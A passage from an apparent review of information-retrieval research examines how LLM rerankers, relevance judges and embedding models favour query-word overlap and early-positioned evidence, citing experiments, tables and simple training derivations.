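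Almost all of GPT-4o's seven-point lead over BM25 comes from the same group. That group makes up a fifth of the claims, so 32% of it is 6.4 points overall. On the other claims, GPT-4o and BM25 both scored 83%.

BGE, a reranker built on Google's Gemma language model, also became less accurate on the other two datasets when the separation was below −0.5. Its accuracy fell from 85% to 31% on NQ and from 92% to 47% on LitQA2. Both results are still above chance, which is at most 25% on NQ, where each question has at least four candidate passages, and about 3% on LitQA2, where each has at least 33. So BGE often found the answer even when a wrong passage matched the question better.

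### Other explanations for the DRUID errors

The separation measure shows where errors occur, but several factors besides overlap could cause them, including missing context. A passage may answer a question about a film without naming the film, which lowers its BM25 score and makes it hard for any reader to recognise as the answer. When Hagström and colleagues put the page title in front of each NQ passage, Cohere's accuracy rose from 65% to 77% and Jina base's from 68% to 78%. BM25 gained only four points, so the added word matches probably explain only a small part of the two rerankers' gains. Titles helped less on DRUID, where many were missing or inaccurate.

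Unclear task wording may also have contributed to the rerankers' errors on DRUID. A bare claim doesn't indicate that the task is to find evidence, and a passage that repeats the claim is at least on the right subject. Turning the claim into a question raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 73% to 83%, and that of the other five rerankers by one to seven points. The passages were the same in both runs and BM25's accuracy barely changed, so at least part of GPT-4o's error came from the instructions. With the new wording, GPT-4o's choices matched the correct labels more often than they matched BM25's choices.

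DRUID's construction also made it hard for neural rerankers to outperform BM25. Its developers used the Cohere reranker to choose the candidate passages, so every candidate had already done well with one neural ranker. This removed many of the easy cases in which such rerankers beat BM25. Agreement with BM25 was also easier to reach because more than one passage per claim must have counted as agreement. For GPT-4o mini, accuracy and agreement with BM25 add up to 109% on the claims with low separation. The total could not exceed 100% if only BM25's first choice had counted, because that passage is always wrong in this group.

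In these results, rerankers from 2024 performed poorly when a wrong passage shared more words with the query. The results can't establish how often the shared words themselves caused the errors, because a passage with many query words is usually also closer to the topic.

### Query words in nonsense passages

Alaofi, Scholer and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of word overlap more directly on LLM relevance judges, which are LLMs that grade how relevant a passage is to a query. Their paper, *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant*, first presented in December 2024, covers nine models from Anthropic, Cohere, Meta and OpenAI. Using three different prompts each, the models graded 4,222 passages for 129 queries. Human assessors had already graded the same passages. The scale ran from 0 (irrelevant) through 1 (related) and 2 (highly relevant) to 3 (perfectly relevant), with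 2 and 3 counting as relevant.

Human assessors had found 33% of the passages relevant. Most of the larger models were much more generous:

| Judge | Passages labelled relevant | "Relevant" labels that humans agreed with | Query words present in false positives | Query words present in true negatives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Command-R+ | 70–84% | 39–45% | 75% | 66% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 50–71% | 44–58% | 78% | 68% |
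| Llama 3 70B | 59–67% | 47–52% | 78% | 68% |
| GPT-4 | 31–57% | 53–68% | 80% | 69% |
| GPT-4o | 32–41% | 63–69% | 81% | 71% |

The ranges cover the three prompts, and the last two columns come from the shortest prompt. A false positive is a passage that the model labelled relevant and the human assessor didn't. False positives contained about ten percentage points more of the query's words than passages that both the model and the assessor rejected. They also contained more than passages that both accepted, which had about 74% of the query's words.

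False positives might simply be closer to the topic, so Alaofi and colleagues added query words to irrelevant texts. Some were nonsense passages made of 100 words drawn at random from a collection of American English, and others were real passages that both the human assessor and the model being tested had graded 0. They inserted either the whole query at a random point in each text or its words one by one at separate points, which left the correct grade at 0.

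With the shortest prompt, GPT-4 graded about 26% of the nonsense passages (about 14 of 53, one per query) "perfectly relevant" when they contained the whole query. It made this error less often when the query words were scattered through the passage, or when it was given either of two longer prompts, one of which asked for an explanation. GPT-4o, released about a year after GPT-4, was quite resistant to added query words, especially in the nonsense passages.

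Adding query words to real passages caused errors more often, but GPT-4 mostly gave these passages a grade of 1. I wouldn't count all of these as serious errors. The prompt defines grade 1 as a passage that seems related to the query but doesn't answer it, which fairly describes a passage that contains the question. Grade 1 also counts as non-relevant when the grades are reduced to two. I consider the grades of 3 for nonsense passages much more serious errors.

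Researchers usually check an LLM judge by measuring its overall agreement with human assessors. Across the combinations of model and prompt, judges with higher agreement usually made smaller errors on the stuffed passages, but agreement accounted for less than half of the variation in average error (correlation −0.68). Judges given the shortest prompt agreed well with assessors but did badly on the stuffing tests.

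Adding a sentence that declared the passage an exact answer worked less well than adding the query. All the larger models except Command-R+ gave a grade of 0 to every nonsense passage with this sentence. Alaofi and colleagues cite evidence that word matching sways human assessors as well.

### Later tests on LLM judges

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, separated the query's words from its meaning. They tested four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and started from passages that both the model and a human assessor had graded 0. At the beginning of each passage they added one of three sentences. For the query "do goldfish grow", these were:

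- an answer without the query's words, which said that "orange cyprinids" get bigger throughout their lives
- a sentence with the query's words and no answer, which said that the terms "goldfish" and "grow" appear together as an example of word grouping
- the query itself.

Gemma 3 4B graded the word-grouping sentence about as highly as the real answer, and gave most passages a 3 once they contained the query. Qwen 3 8B mostly kept its grade of 0 for the word-grouping sentence. Qwen and Mistral 7B were fairly resistant to the bare query. So query words alone can still raise a grade, but how much they raise it depends heavily on the model.

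Most models gave the passages with a real answer a 1 or a 2 and rarely a 3. Yu and colleagues interpret this as a failure to recognise meaning without matching words, but a 2 seems right to me, and only the 1s clearly undervalue the answer. On the scale that Alaofi and colleagues used, a passage gets a 2 when its answer is "hidden amongst extraneous information", which fits an irrelevant passage with one good sentence at the start well.

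The same paper reports that LLM judges overrate passages far more often than they underrate them. Part of this gap comes from the test data. On the 2019 queries, with passages graded as either relevant or non-relevant, Llama 3.2 3B overrated 18.8% of all passages and underrated 11.1%. But human assessors had judged only 27% of the passages relevant, and only the non-relevant ones could be overrated. Llama wrongly accepted about 26% of the non-relevant passages and wrongly rejected about 41% of the relevant ones, so it was not lenient. Gemma was lenient, wrongly accepting about 52% of the non-relevant passages and wrongly rejecting about 14% of the relevant ones.

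Other judges are stricter than people. In *LLMs as Assessors*, Saha, Mitra and Dutta (2026) tested judges on Wikipedia articles in which human assessors had highlighted the relevant text. Llama 3.1 8B accepted at least 90% of the relevant articles, but also about 70% of the non-relevant ones that search systems had ranked in the top 100. GPT-4.1-mini accepted only 61% to 72% of the relevant articles and rejected nearly 80% of the same non-relevant ones. GPT-4o-mini was stricter still. Overrating therefore depends on the model and prompt.

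A strict LLM judge may still accept an article for the wrong reason. Saha and colleagues asked the models to copy the relevant parts of articles that people had found relevant. With one set of examples in the prompt, people had highlighted about 62% of the text that GPT-4.1-mini copied for the 2009 queries, and the model copied about 72% of the text they had highlighted. With another set of examples, Llama copied more than half of the article in 81% of cases, so its selections are weak evidence of which words led it to accept the article.

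As of late 2026, all these judges are small or several generations old. The strong results for GPT-4o and Qwen suggest that better models are less affected by pasted query words, but they don't show how the best current models respond.

### Why weak agreement with BM25 doesn't settle the matter

*Diagnosing LLM Reranker Behavior Under Fixed Evidence Pools* compared three LLMs' rankings of groups of eight news articles with BM25's. Every ranker received the same articles, so differences in the initial search couldn't affect the comparison. The correlations with BM25 were weak to moderate, ranging from 0.19 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.41 for GPT-5-mini. If shared words misled the LLMs, one might expect their rankings to resemble BM25's more closely.

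Saha and colleagues found similarly weak correlations when Llama judged relevance. Among the non-relevant articles that search systems had ranked highly, the probability of relevance Llama assigned had a rank correlation of only 0.18 to 0.20 with the BM25 score. They concluded, contrary to Alaofi and colleagues, that query words were not a strong cause of Llama's false positives.

Both results count against the idea that LLMs effectively rank by BM25, but they are much weaker evidence about whether word overlap causes errors. A correlation describes a ranker's order over all the texts it received, so it can barely reflect a strong response to a cue that those texts seldom contain. For example, a reranker might judge evidence perfectly except that it moves any text containing the exact query to the top. In the news test, this flaw would hardly change the correlation, because the query was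 the opening sentence of an editor's summary, which articles would rarely repeat word for word. Yet anyone could exploit the flaw by pasting the query into a page.

The texts in both tests also shared much of their vocabulary. All eight articles in a group covered the same subject, and the Wikipedia articles had reached the top 100 partly because they matched the query. When every candidate contains most of the query words, small differences in word counts and length decide BM25's order. Even a ranker that relied heavily on overlap might not reproduce that order, especially if it also counted related words as partial matches, as the attention heads in MiniLM do.

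On NQ, BGE often disagreed with BM25 but still made overlap-related errors. It agreed with BM25's choice on only about half of the questions, but about two-thirds of its errors fell in the 32% of questions where BM25 scored a wrong passage clearly higher than the correct one. BGE's correlation with BM25 would therefore have been a poor guide to where it failed.

### Passing the preference on through training labels

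A model trained on an LLM judge's grades can learn the judge's mistakes. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (Balog, Metzler and Qin, 2025) reports that Microsoft's Bing search engine has used LLM labels alongside human ones since late 2022. In a standard recipe from *RankLLM* (2025), a software package for reranking with LLMs, BM25 retrieves the top 20 passages for each query, GPT-4 ranks them, and a smaller reranker is trained to reproduce GPT-4's ranking.

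A simple model shows why some of the labeller's mistakes survive this process and others don't. Suppose the LLM's grade for a passage *x* is

$$t(x)=r(x)+\lambda\,o(x)+\varepsilon$$

where *r* is the passage's true relevance, *o* is its overlap with the query, λ is the weight the LLM wrongly gives to overlap, and ε is random error that averages zero. If the smaller ranker trains by reducing the squared difference between its own score and the LLM's grade, then with enough data and capacity its score approaches

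$$s(x)=r(x)+\lambda\,o(x)$$

Random errors in the LLM's labels cancel out, but the bias toward word overlap remains in full. Suppose each label is the passage's relevance plus λ times its overlap, with λ = 0.5. A passage with a relevance of 2 and an overlap of 1 gets 2.5, while one with a relevance of 1 and an overlap of 4 gets 3.0. The new ranker learns to put the less relevant passage first, and collecting more labels from the same LLM only reinforces this error.

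The excess of "relevant" labels matters for training mainly because it is larger for passages with more query words. General leniency is less harmful. If a judge added half a point to every grade, the order of the passages would stay the same, and a ranker trained on those grades would sort passages just as well. The added half point would do damage, however, if engineers turned the grades into yes-or-no labels at a fixed cut-off.

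There is some evidence that LLM judges' errors are systematic. Mohtadi and Demartini (2026), in *Query-Document Dense Vectors for LLM Relevance Judgment Bias Analysis*, grouped similar query-document pairs and compared LLM labels with human ones in each group. Disagreements recurred for particular kinds of query, most often requests for definitions, questions about policy and ambiguous queries. A smaller ranker can learn errors that follow a pattern like this.

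Filtering the labels by confidence would probably leave most of the false ones in place. In the tests by Yu and colleagues, Gemma assigned an average probability of 0.987 to its correct "relevant" labels on the 2019 queries and 0.989 to its false ones.

The choice of queries and candidates can favour overlap before any LLM assigns a grade. If BM25 selects the 20 passages, the new ranker never trains on a relevant passage that shares no words with its query. *Enhancing Transformer-Based Rerankers with Synthetic Data and LLM-Based Supervision* (2025) describes a method in which an LLM reads a passage and writes a query that the passage answers, and an LLM then judges which other passages are relevant to that query. The LLM is likely to reuse some of the passage's words when it writes the query, so the correct passage would share unusually many words with it.

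Researchers suspect a similar effect with the order of passages in a prompt. *LLM-based Listwise Reranking under the Effect of Positional Bias* (2026) proposes that an uneven spread of relevant passages in the training data strengthens a listwise reranker's preference for passages that come early in its input.

There are good theoretical reasons to worry that rankers trained on LLM labels will inherit a bias toward word overlap, but the papers discussed here don't measure this effect. Alaofi and colleagues warn of bias in such rankers, and *Querit-Reranker* (2026), which presents a multilingual reranker trained on another model's scores, acknowledges that those scores may pass on biases. Confirming the effect would require training rankers on labels with different degrees of overlap bias, then testing them on passages with query words inserted.

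A labeller's accuracy is a poor guide to how well rerankers trained on its labels will perform. In *Equal Ranking Quality, Different Decisions* (2026), one version of the Qwen3-4B model scored passages one at a time and another scored 20 at a time. The first was better at ranking known correct passages highly, yet rerankers trained on its labels did worse. Matching its score distribution to the second version's didn't close the gap.

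Evaluation with LLM labels could hide an inherited preference. Balog and colleagues sorted BM25's top 100 passages by their human grades, which by definition gives the best possible order of those candidates according to the assessors. They compared this ideal order with RankT5, a reranker built on the T5 language model, using first human grades and then grades from Gemini 1.5 Pro:

| Order of the 2019 test passages | nDCG@10, human grades | nDCG@10, Gemini 1.5 Pro grades |
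| --- | --- | --- |
| BM25 | 0.506 | 0.712 |
| RankT5 | 0.731 | 0.916 |
| Ideal order by human grades | 0.892 | 0.864 |

When Gemini grades the documents, RankT5's ranking scores higher than a ranking sorted by the human assessors' grades. Errors in Gemini's grades that were independent of RankT5 would be unlikely to cause this, so the two models must share some preferences that the assessors don't. Some of these could be correct judgements that the assessors missed. The comparison can't show whether a preference for word overlap is one of the shared preferences.

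Meng, Mo and colleagues (2026) used eight rerankers as judges in *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges*. Each judge tended to rate the ranker built on the same model highest, followed by others from the same family. The judges also often rated BM25 more highly than a GPT-4o judge did. Giving too much credit for words shared by the query and passage could explain this, but so could other shared preferences. Rerankers that generate reasoning before they answer agreed with human assessors more consistently across test sets than the older T5 rerankers did. But the stuffing tests on GPT-4 showed that good agreement with people on ordinary passages doesn't guarantee that a judge will reject nonsense containing the query.

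## Where in a document the evidence appears

Many embedding models tend to score a document higher when its relevant text comes early. Much of this bias comes from training data in which the answers come early. When researchers trained eight language models on answers from the start, middle or end of documents, the resulting models ranked documents higher if the answer was in the position used in training. The bias can't have come from BM25, which doesn't take position into account. Cross-encoders can learn the same bias, although several recent ones show almost none.

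An answer's position within a document differs from two other kinds of position. The first is a result's position on the results page. People click more often on results near the top, so a ranker trained on clicks can learn to treat a high position as a sign of relevance. The second is a passage's position in a language model's prompt. LLMs often make poor use of text in the middle of a long prompt, but *Do RAG Systems Really Suffer From Positional Bias?* (2025) found only a marginal effect in realistic systems that answer questions from search results. The searches also returned misleading passages, and a poor position in the prompt reduced the influence of both these and the relevant ones. Ordering the passages to suit the model worked no better than shuffling them.

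### Early answers in MS MARCO

Hofstätter, Lipani and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating the Position Bias of Transformer Models in Passage Re-Ranking*, matched the answers in two datasets to the passages they came from. The answers clustered near the start of the passage in MS MARCO but were spread much more evenly in SQuAD 2.0, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs.

The difference between MS MARCO and SQuAD may come from how they were made. MS MARCO's editors had a question and about ten passages, and they may have favoured passages with an early answer. SQuAD's annotators wrote questions about a paragraph they had already been given. In an earlier study that Hofstätter and colleagues cite, people who judged one passage at a time found answers in all parts of it about equally often. The skew in MS MARCO may therefore reflect how its editors worked more than where answers usually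 appear.

To find out whether rankers had learned the skew, Hofstätter and colleagues cut each passage at a random word and swapped the two parts. This rotation keeps the words and the relevance label but can move the answer anywhere in the passage. They trained a cross-encoder and an embedding model, both built on DistilBERT, on either the original or the rotated passages, then tested each ranker on both sets. The table gives the nDCG@10 scores.

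| Ranker | Training passages | Original test passages | Rotated test passages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cross-encoder | Original | 0.432 | 0.395 |
| Cross-encoder | Rotated | 0.416 | 0.415 |
| Embedding model | Original | 0.373 | 0.329 |
| Embedding model | Rotated | 0.362 | 0.364 |

With ordinary training, rotation cost the cross-encoder 9% of its score and the embedding model 12%. With rotated training, it cost them almost nothing.

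A rotated passage is also slightly broken text, so some of the loss could come from unfamiliar input, as with the shuffled passages in ABNIRML. The SQuAD results suggest this effect is small. When a cross-encoder was trained on ordinary SQuAD paragraphs, its score fell only from 0.908 to 0.902 on rotated ones, although scores that high leave less room to see a difference.

A third ranker, TK, keeps a separate vector for each word, so the researchers could check whether position affected the vectors. They measured how much the similarity between two occurrences of the same word fell as the occurrences got farther apart. The average drop in cosine similarity was 0.176 after training on MS MARCO, 0.056 after training on SQuAD, and 0.021 after training on rotated MS MARCO passages. The vectors thus encoded more information about position after training on the more skewed dataset.

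Relevant passages also tend to appear early in full web pages. In *Understanding Performance of Long-Document Ranking Models through Comprehensive Evaluation and Leaderboarding*, Boytsov, Akinpelu and colleagues (2022) traced about 85% of the relevant MS MARCO passages to the pages they came from. Of these passages, 86% started within the first 477 tokens, although the pages averaged about 1,400 tokens. In a separate sample that crowd workers annotated, the figure was 84%.

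Cutting documents off at 512 tokens lowers rankers' scores only slightly on standard test sets. Boytsov and colleagues compared more than 20 long-document rankers with versions of the same models that read only the first 512 tokens. Reading the rest of the document improved the average score by at most 5%.

### How training produces the preference

Coelho, Martins and colleagues (2024), in *Dwell in the Beginning*, followed one embedding model through its training to find out when the preference appeared. They started from T5-base, extended it to accept 2,048 tokens, and trained it in three stages:

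1. **Language modelling.** The model filled in short gaps in web documents.
2. **Contrastive pre-training.** The model learned to give similar vectors to two random excerpts from the same document, and less similar vectors to excerpts from different documents.
3. **Fine-tuning.** The model learned to match MS MARCO queries to the documents labelled relevant.

After each of the first two training stages, they split documents into ten equal parts and compared the vector for each part with the vector for the whole document. After language modelling, the similarities were about even across the parts. After contrastive pre-training, they fell from the start of the document towards the end, so the document's vector represented its opening best.

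The test after fine-tuning used 1,130 queries and moved the relevant passage to ten different places in its document. Retrieval improved when the passage moved to the very beginning and got worse when it moved anywhere else. More training on MS MARCO widened the gap. RepLLaMA, a 7-billion-parameter embedding model also trained on MS MARCO, showed the same pattern. LLMs differ in how they handle prompts, usually using text near the end better than text in the middle.

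The contrastive stages use a loss of the same form as the one for cross-encoders trained on MS MARCO. The loss falls as the score of the matching document *d*<sup>+</sup> rises relative to the scores of the others in its group *D*, where the score *s<sub>d</sub>* is the cosine similarity between the vectors for the query and document *d*. Although the loss does not refer to position, training strengthens any feature that is higher in matching documents than in the others, and an early match with the query can be such a feature.

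A simplified ranker shows how. Suppose that its score adds up how well the query matches the beginning, middle and end of a document, with a weight for each:

$$s_d=w_B\,b_d+w_M\,m_d+w_E\,e_d$$

The slope of the loss with respect to the weight on the beginning is

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial w_B}=\sum_{d\in D}p_d\,b_d-b_{d^+},\qquad p_d=\frac{\exp(s_d)}{\sum_{d'\in D}\exp(s_{d'})}$$

Training moves each weight against its slope, so *w<sub>B</sub>* grows when the beginning of the matching document fits the query better than the weighted average beginning in the group. If every answer in the training data comes early, a matching document might have match values of 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2 for its beginning, middle and end, while a non-matching one has 0.2 for all three. The slope for the beginning is then negative, so *w<sub>B</sub>* rises. The slopes for the middle and end are zero, so those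 weights don't change.

This can reverse the ranking of documents in later searches. With all three weights at 1, a document with its answer at the end (0.2, 0.2, 0.8) scores 1.2, and a document with no answer but a similar-sounding opening (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) scores 1.0. Once training has raised *w<sub>B</sub>* to 3, the document without the answer ranks higher, with a score of 2.2 against 1.6.

If the training answers are spread evenly across the three parts of a document, the parts are equally informative on average and no part's weight grows larger than the others. A real embedding model has no such weights, but it can still favor the opening by letting those tokens contribute more to the document's vector.

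This account fits fine-tuning better than contrastive pre-training. The pre-training excerpts came from random places, so no label favoured early text, yet the preference had already appeared by the end of that stage. Coelho and colleagues suggest that web pages often put their most representative text first, as news stories do. This may not be the whole explanation, because an excerpt from the middle of a page doesn't begin with the page's summary. Excerpt length could also have contributed. Each excerpt covered between 10% and 50% of the input, so the model was not trained at this stage to turn a full-length document into a vector.

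### Which rankers lose accuracy on late evidence

Moving a passage can make a document incoherent, which may affect the score. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Position Bias in Modern Information Retrieval*, avoided this by leaving documents intact and grouping questions by where in the document the answer appears. An earlier version of the study, *Benchmarking the Myopic Trap* (2025), describes two test sets. SQuAD-PosQ has 92,749 questions about passages that average 117 words. FineWeb-PosQ uses 13,902 educational web passages of 500 to 1,024 words, with questions that GPT-4o mini wrote about the beginning, middle or end of each passage.

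The table gives nDCG@10 from the earlier version for seven of the twelve rankers.

| Ranker | SQuAD, answer in first 100 characters | SQuAD, answer after character 500 | FineWeb, beginning | FineWeb, middle | FineWeb, end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BM25 | 0.766 | 0.795 | 0.896 | 0.896 | 0.888 |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | 0.852 | 0.711 | 0.861 | 0.838 | 0.821 |
| NV-Embed-v2 | 0.930 | 0.907 | 0.874 | 0.884 | 0.881 |
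| BGE-M3, one vector per document | 0.845 | 0.746 | 0.886 | 0.848 | 0.804 |
| BGE-M3, one vector per token | 0.899 | 0.864 | 0.921 | 0.902 | 0.867 |
| ColBERTv2 | 0.919 | 0.846 | 0.887 | 0.778 | 0.643 |
| BGE reranker v2-M3 | 0.935 | 0.945 | 0.952 | 0.952 | 0.947 |

Most of the embedding models lost accuracy as the answer came later in the passage, and so did both late-interaction models, which keep one vector per token. BM25 and the three cross-encoders hardly changed. They should have done worse too if questions about the end of a passage were simply harder, so question difficulty doesn't explain the drop.

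ColBERTv2's score may have fallen from 0.887 to 0.643 because the software cut off the ends of long passages before the model could process them. ColBERTv2 is built on BERT, which accepts at most 512 tokens, and many of the FineWeb passages are longer than that. BGE-M3 accepts much longer inputs, so it is a fairer test of late interaction. Its score fell less with one vector per token than with one per document, although the researchers tested the late-interaction models and cross-encoders on smaller samples of the questions.

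To summarise such results in one number, Zeng and colleagues introduced the Position Sensitivity Index (PSI). If *s* is the list of a ranker's scores for the different positions, then

$$\text{PSI}=1-\frac{\min(s)}{\max(s)}$$

The OpenAI model's highest score on SQuAD-PosQ was 0.852 and its lowest was 0.711, so its PSI is 1 − 0.711/0.852 = 0.17. A ranker with the same score at every position has a PSI of 0.

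The index does not show which position a ranker favours. For example, BM25's PSI of 0.06 on SQuAD-PosQ does not show that its score is lowest for the earliest answers. The index also depends on how high the scores are overall. A fall from 0.90 to 0.80 gives a PSI of 0.11, while a fall of the same size from 0.30 to 0.20 gives 0.33.

The PosIR benchmark measures the effect of position separately from that of document length by comparing positions only among documents of similar length. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position-Aware Heterogeneous Information Retrieval Benchmark*, had an LLM write queries about particular spans of text in 31 subject areas, and kept a query only if deleting its span made the document less relevant. Translations extend the benchmark to ten languages. The researchers tested ten embedding models, but not BM25 or cross-encoders.

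The average PSI rose from 0.18 for documents of up to 512 tokens to 0.41 for those between 1,536 and 2,048. Part of the rise may come from lower scores on long documents in general. For gte-multilingual-base, nDCG@10 fell from 0.61 on the shortest documents to 0.32 on the longest, while PSI rose from 0.21 to 0.62.

The strength of the position preference varied widely between models. On the longest documents, inf-retriever-v1 had a PSI of only 0.18, so embedding models don't always have a strong preference. NV-Embed-v2 had a PSI of 0.81 and favoured evidence near the end, although it had been one of the models least affected by position on the shorter English passages in the 2025 study. Its developers had trained it mostly on short English texts, and its average score on the longest PosIR documents was only 0.16.

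#### Cross-encoders

*Benchmarking the Myopic Trap* attributes the cross-encoders' even scores to their design. A cross-encoder processes the query and document together, so it can look for a match anywhere in the text, which an embedding model can't do. But this advantage doesn't guarantee even scores. The cross-encoder that Hofstätter and colleagues trained on MS MARCO still lost 9% when they rotated the passages.

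Long documents can expose a much larger weakness. Boytsov and colleagues built a test collection called MS MARCO FarRelevant by joining passages so that the relevant one never started before token 512. They tested cross-encoders trained on ordinary MS MARCO documents, then trained them further on 50,000 queries from the new collection. Each score below is a mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1 divided by the rank of the relevant document.

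| Method | After ordinary training | After further training on late evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First search, before reranking | 0.207 | 0.207 |
| BERT, first 512 tokens only | 0.016 | 0.090 |
| BERT, highest-scoring chunk of the document | 0.297 | 0.328 |
| Longformer, whole document | 0.233 | 0.399 |
| MOSAIC, whole document | 0.120 | 0.397 |

After ordinary training, MOSAIC, a BERT-style model for long inputs, ranked the candidates worse than the first search had. After further training, its score more than tripled and it beat the chunking method. The model had always been able to use late text, but its original training did little to reward this. Chunking worked well from the start, probably because a passage from deep in a document sits near the beginning of its own chunk. The documents in this collection are unrelated passages joined together, so the exact scores may not apply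 to real pages.

The difference between these cross-encoders and the ones with even scores could come from their training data, the length of the test documents, or both. Given the findings of Boytsov and colleagues, it is unsafe to assume that every reranker will correct an embedding model's preference for early text. A reranker also can't restore a document that the first search didn't return.

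### Training the same models on different positions

The evidence from MS MARCO is suggestive, but rankers trained on it differ from other rankers in many ways besides the position of the answers. Yu, Han and Park (2026), in *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?*, isolated the effect of position by changing where the evidence appeared in the training data and keeping the rest of the training the same.

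They divided English Wikipedia articles into three equal parts and had GPT-4o mini write a query that only one part could answer. Three cross-encoders then scored each part separately, and a query passed only if all three models scored the intended part well above the other two. About 481,000 of 2.9 million queries passed. In a later check with an LLM, the intended part alone contained the answer in 90% of cases.

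Of the queries that passed, 70% were about the beginning of an article. Training on all of them would have recreated much of MS MARCO's skew, so the researchers drew four training sets of about 41,000 examples each, with the same mix of document lengths. The evidence came only from the beginning in one set, only from the middle in another and only from the end in a third. In the fourth, it came equally from all three.

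The eight base models had between 110 million and 1.1 billion parameters. Four were encoders, like BERT, in which every token can attend to every other, and four were decoders, like GPT-2, in which a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The models also differed in how they represent position, and one, TinyLlama-NoPE, does not represent it explicitly. None had yet been trained for search. Fine-tuning each model on each set produced 32 embedding models.

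All eight base models came to favour answers in the same position as those in their training data. When the answer was in the first 100 characters of a SQuAD passage, Qwen3-0.6B scored 0.672 if trained on answers at the beginning and 0.415 if trained on answers at the end. When the answer came after character 500, the scores were 0.407 and 0.702 respectively. The table gives the PSI of every model on SQuAD-PosQ.

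| Base model | Trained on beginnings | Trained on middles | Trained on ends | Trained evenly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT-base | 0.281 | 0.371 | 0.533 | 0.136 |
| Longformer-base | 0.304 | 0.236 | 0.331 | 0.143 |
| ModernBERT-base | 0.433 | 0.286 | 0.341 | 0.088 |
| ModernBERT-large | 0.348 | 0.166 | 0.335 | 0.082 |
| GPT-2-medium | 0.592 | 0.233 | 0.431 | 0.080 |
| BLOOM-560M | 0.536 | 0.290 | 0.431 | 0.080 |
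| TinyLlama-NoPE | 0.561 | 0.271 | 0.389 | 0.132 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.395 | 0.283 | 0.409 | 0.068 |

Training with evidence spread evenly across positions produced the lowest PSI every time. It also gave the best average nDCG@10 for five of the eight models and came within 0.007 of the best for the other three, so it did not lower the PSI by making retrieval equally poor at every position. Yu and colleagues report that balanced data reduced the PSI by 56% to 87% across SQuAD-PosQ, FineWeb-PosQ and PosIR.

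That range compares training on evenly distributed evidence positions with training on the worst of the three skewed sets for each model. For an engineer who now trains on MS MARCO, the more relevant comparison is with training on evidence at the beginning of documents. There, the reduction in PSI was smaller in some cases: 52% for BERT-base on SQuAD-PosQ and only 23% for Qwen3-0.6B on PosIR, where it fell from 0.341 to 0.261.

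The training sets may have differed in more than position. Wikipedia articles define their subject first and give details later, so the queries in each set probably asked for different kinds of information. To separate the effects of position and content, Yu and colleagues placed the part of a document with the answer first, in the middle or last, alongside the same two other parts. For ModernBERT-base, position accounted for 83% to 92% of the variation in average scores after skewed training and 0.1% after even training. For Qwen3-0.6B trained on beginnings, position accounted for 67% and the kind of content for another 28%. So the models with skewed training had mostly learned to prefer a place in the document, and to a lesser extent the kind of text usually found there.

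The preference also carried over to other languages. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B only on English, then tested it on 66,639 human-written Korean questions. The model trained on beginnings scored 0.639 for answers in the first 100 characters and 0.300 for those after character 500. The model trained on ends scored 0.351 for the early answers and 0.604 for the late ones. The preference is therefore unlikely to come from something specific to English wording or to the way GPT-4o mini writes queries.

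The models were small, and their training was short and simple. Yu and colleagues left out hard negatives, the near-miss documents that engineers usually add, because the method of choosing them might have introduced its own position skew. The experiment shows that training data can set the direction of the preference, but it doesn't measure how much of the preference in a commercial embedding model comes from training data.

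### The role of architecture

The design of the network also gives reason to expect a preference for early text. In a decoder, tokens can influence later tokens but not earlier ones, and a theoretical analysis that Yu and colleagues cite proves that this favours early tokens more strongly as layers are added. Encoders don't have this restriction but also favour early text, so the restriction can't be the general cause.

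Schuhmacher, Michail and colleagues (2026), in *Information Representation Fairness in Long-Document Embeddings*, looked for the cause in attention. They joined three to six Wikipedia articles into one document, in every possible order. The joined documents resemble a scanned newspaper page, where the order of the articles is more or less arbitrary. They then compared each document's vector with the vector for each article on its own. Both encoder models they tested represented the first article best. With three German articles, mGTE's average similarity was 0.94 for the first and 0.43 for each of the other two.

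mGTE uses the vector of its opening marker to represent the whole document. When the researchers measured how this marker distributed its attention, the first 128 tokens of text received the most. They then changed the attention weights so that every block of 128 tokens received the same total, without retraining the model. The document's vector became less similar to the first article and more similar to the later ones.

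Changing the attention changed the preference, which is good evidence that attention is part of the mechanism, but it doesn't explain why the attention was uneven. Attention weights depend on learned parameters, so the unevenness could come from the training data. Schuhmacher and colleagues also found that the pattern of attention only partly matched the pattern of similarities, and they calibrated just one model.

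Their comparison of languages suggests that training matters. With three English articles, mGTE's similarities fell from 0.75 to 0.70 to 0.64, a far smaller drop than in German. The network and how it represents position are the same for both languages, so architecture alone can't explain the difference.

To test the role of architecture, Yu and colleagues set BERT's position vectors to zero and kept them there during training. BERT still retrieved documents reasonably well, but training on beginnings or ends no longer made it favour either. A model thus needs some way to represent position before it can learn to favour one. TinyLlama-NoPE only appears to be an exception, because a decoder can infer position from how many earlier tokens it can attend to.

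The training data seems to influence which position a model favours more than the architecture does. Before fine-tuning, removing the last third of a document changed Qwen3-0.6B's vector far more than removing either of the other thirds. After training on beginnings, removing the first third had by far the largest effect. The direction of ModernBERT's preference also stayed the same across four ways of combining its token vectors into a document vector.

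When Yu and colleagues moved the relevant passage to different positions in MS MARCO documents, GPT-2's query-document similarity was highest with the passage at the very end, even after training on examples with it at the beginning. Its retrieval scores on SQuAD-PosQ nevertheless followed the positions in the training data.

Across PosIR's ten models, PSI had no clear link to model size, attention type or the method of building the document vector. This is weaker evidence against an architectural cause, because the models also differed in their training data, which could hide an effect of architecture.

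### Benchmarks that reward the preference

A ranker with a strong preference for early text can outscore one that treats positions more evenly if the test answers also come early. Yu and colleagues found this on three test sets from BEIR, a widely used collection of search benchmarks. Most of the evidence comes near the start of the document in HotpotQA, whose questions draw on more than one Wikipedia article, and in FEVER, which has factual claims to check against Wikipedia. The evidence is more spread out in SciFact, which has scientific claims to check against research abstracts. The table gives nDCG@10, averaged over the eight base models.

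| Test set | Trained on beginnings | Trained on middles | Trained on ends | Trained evenly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
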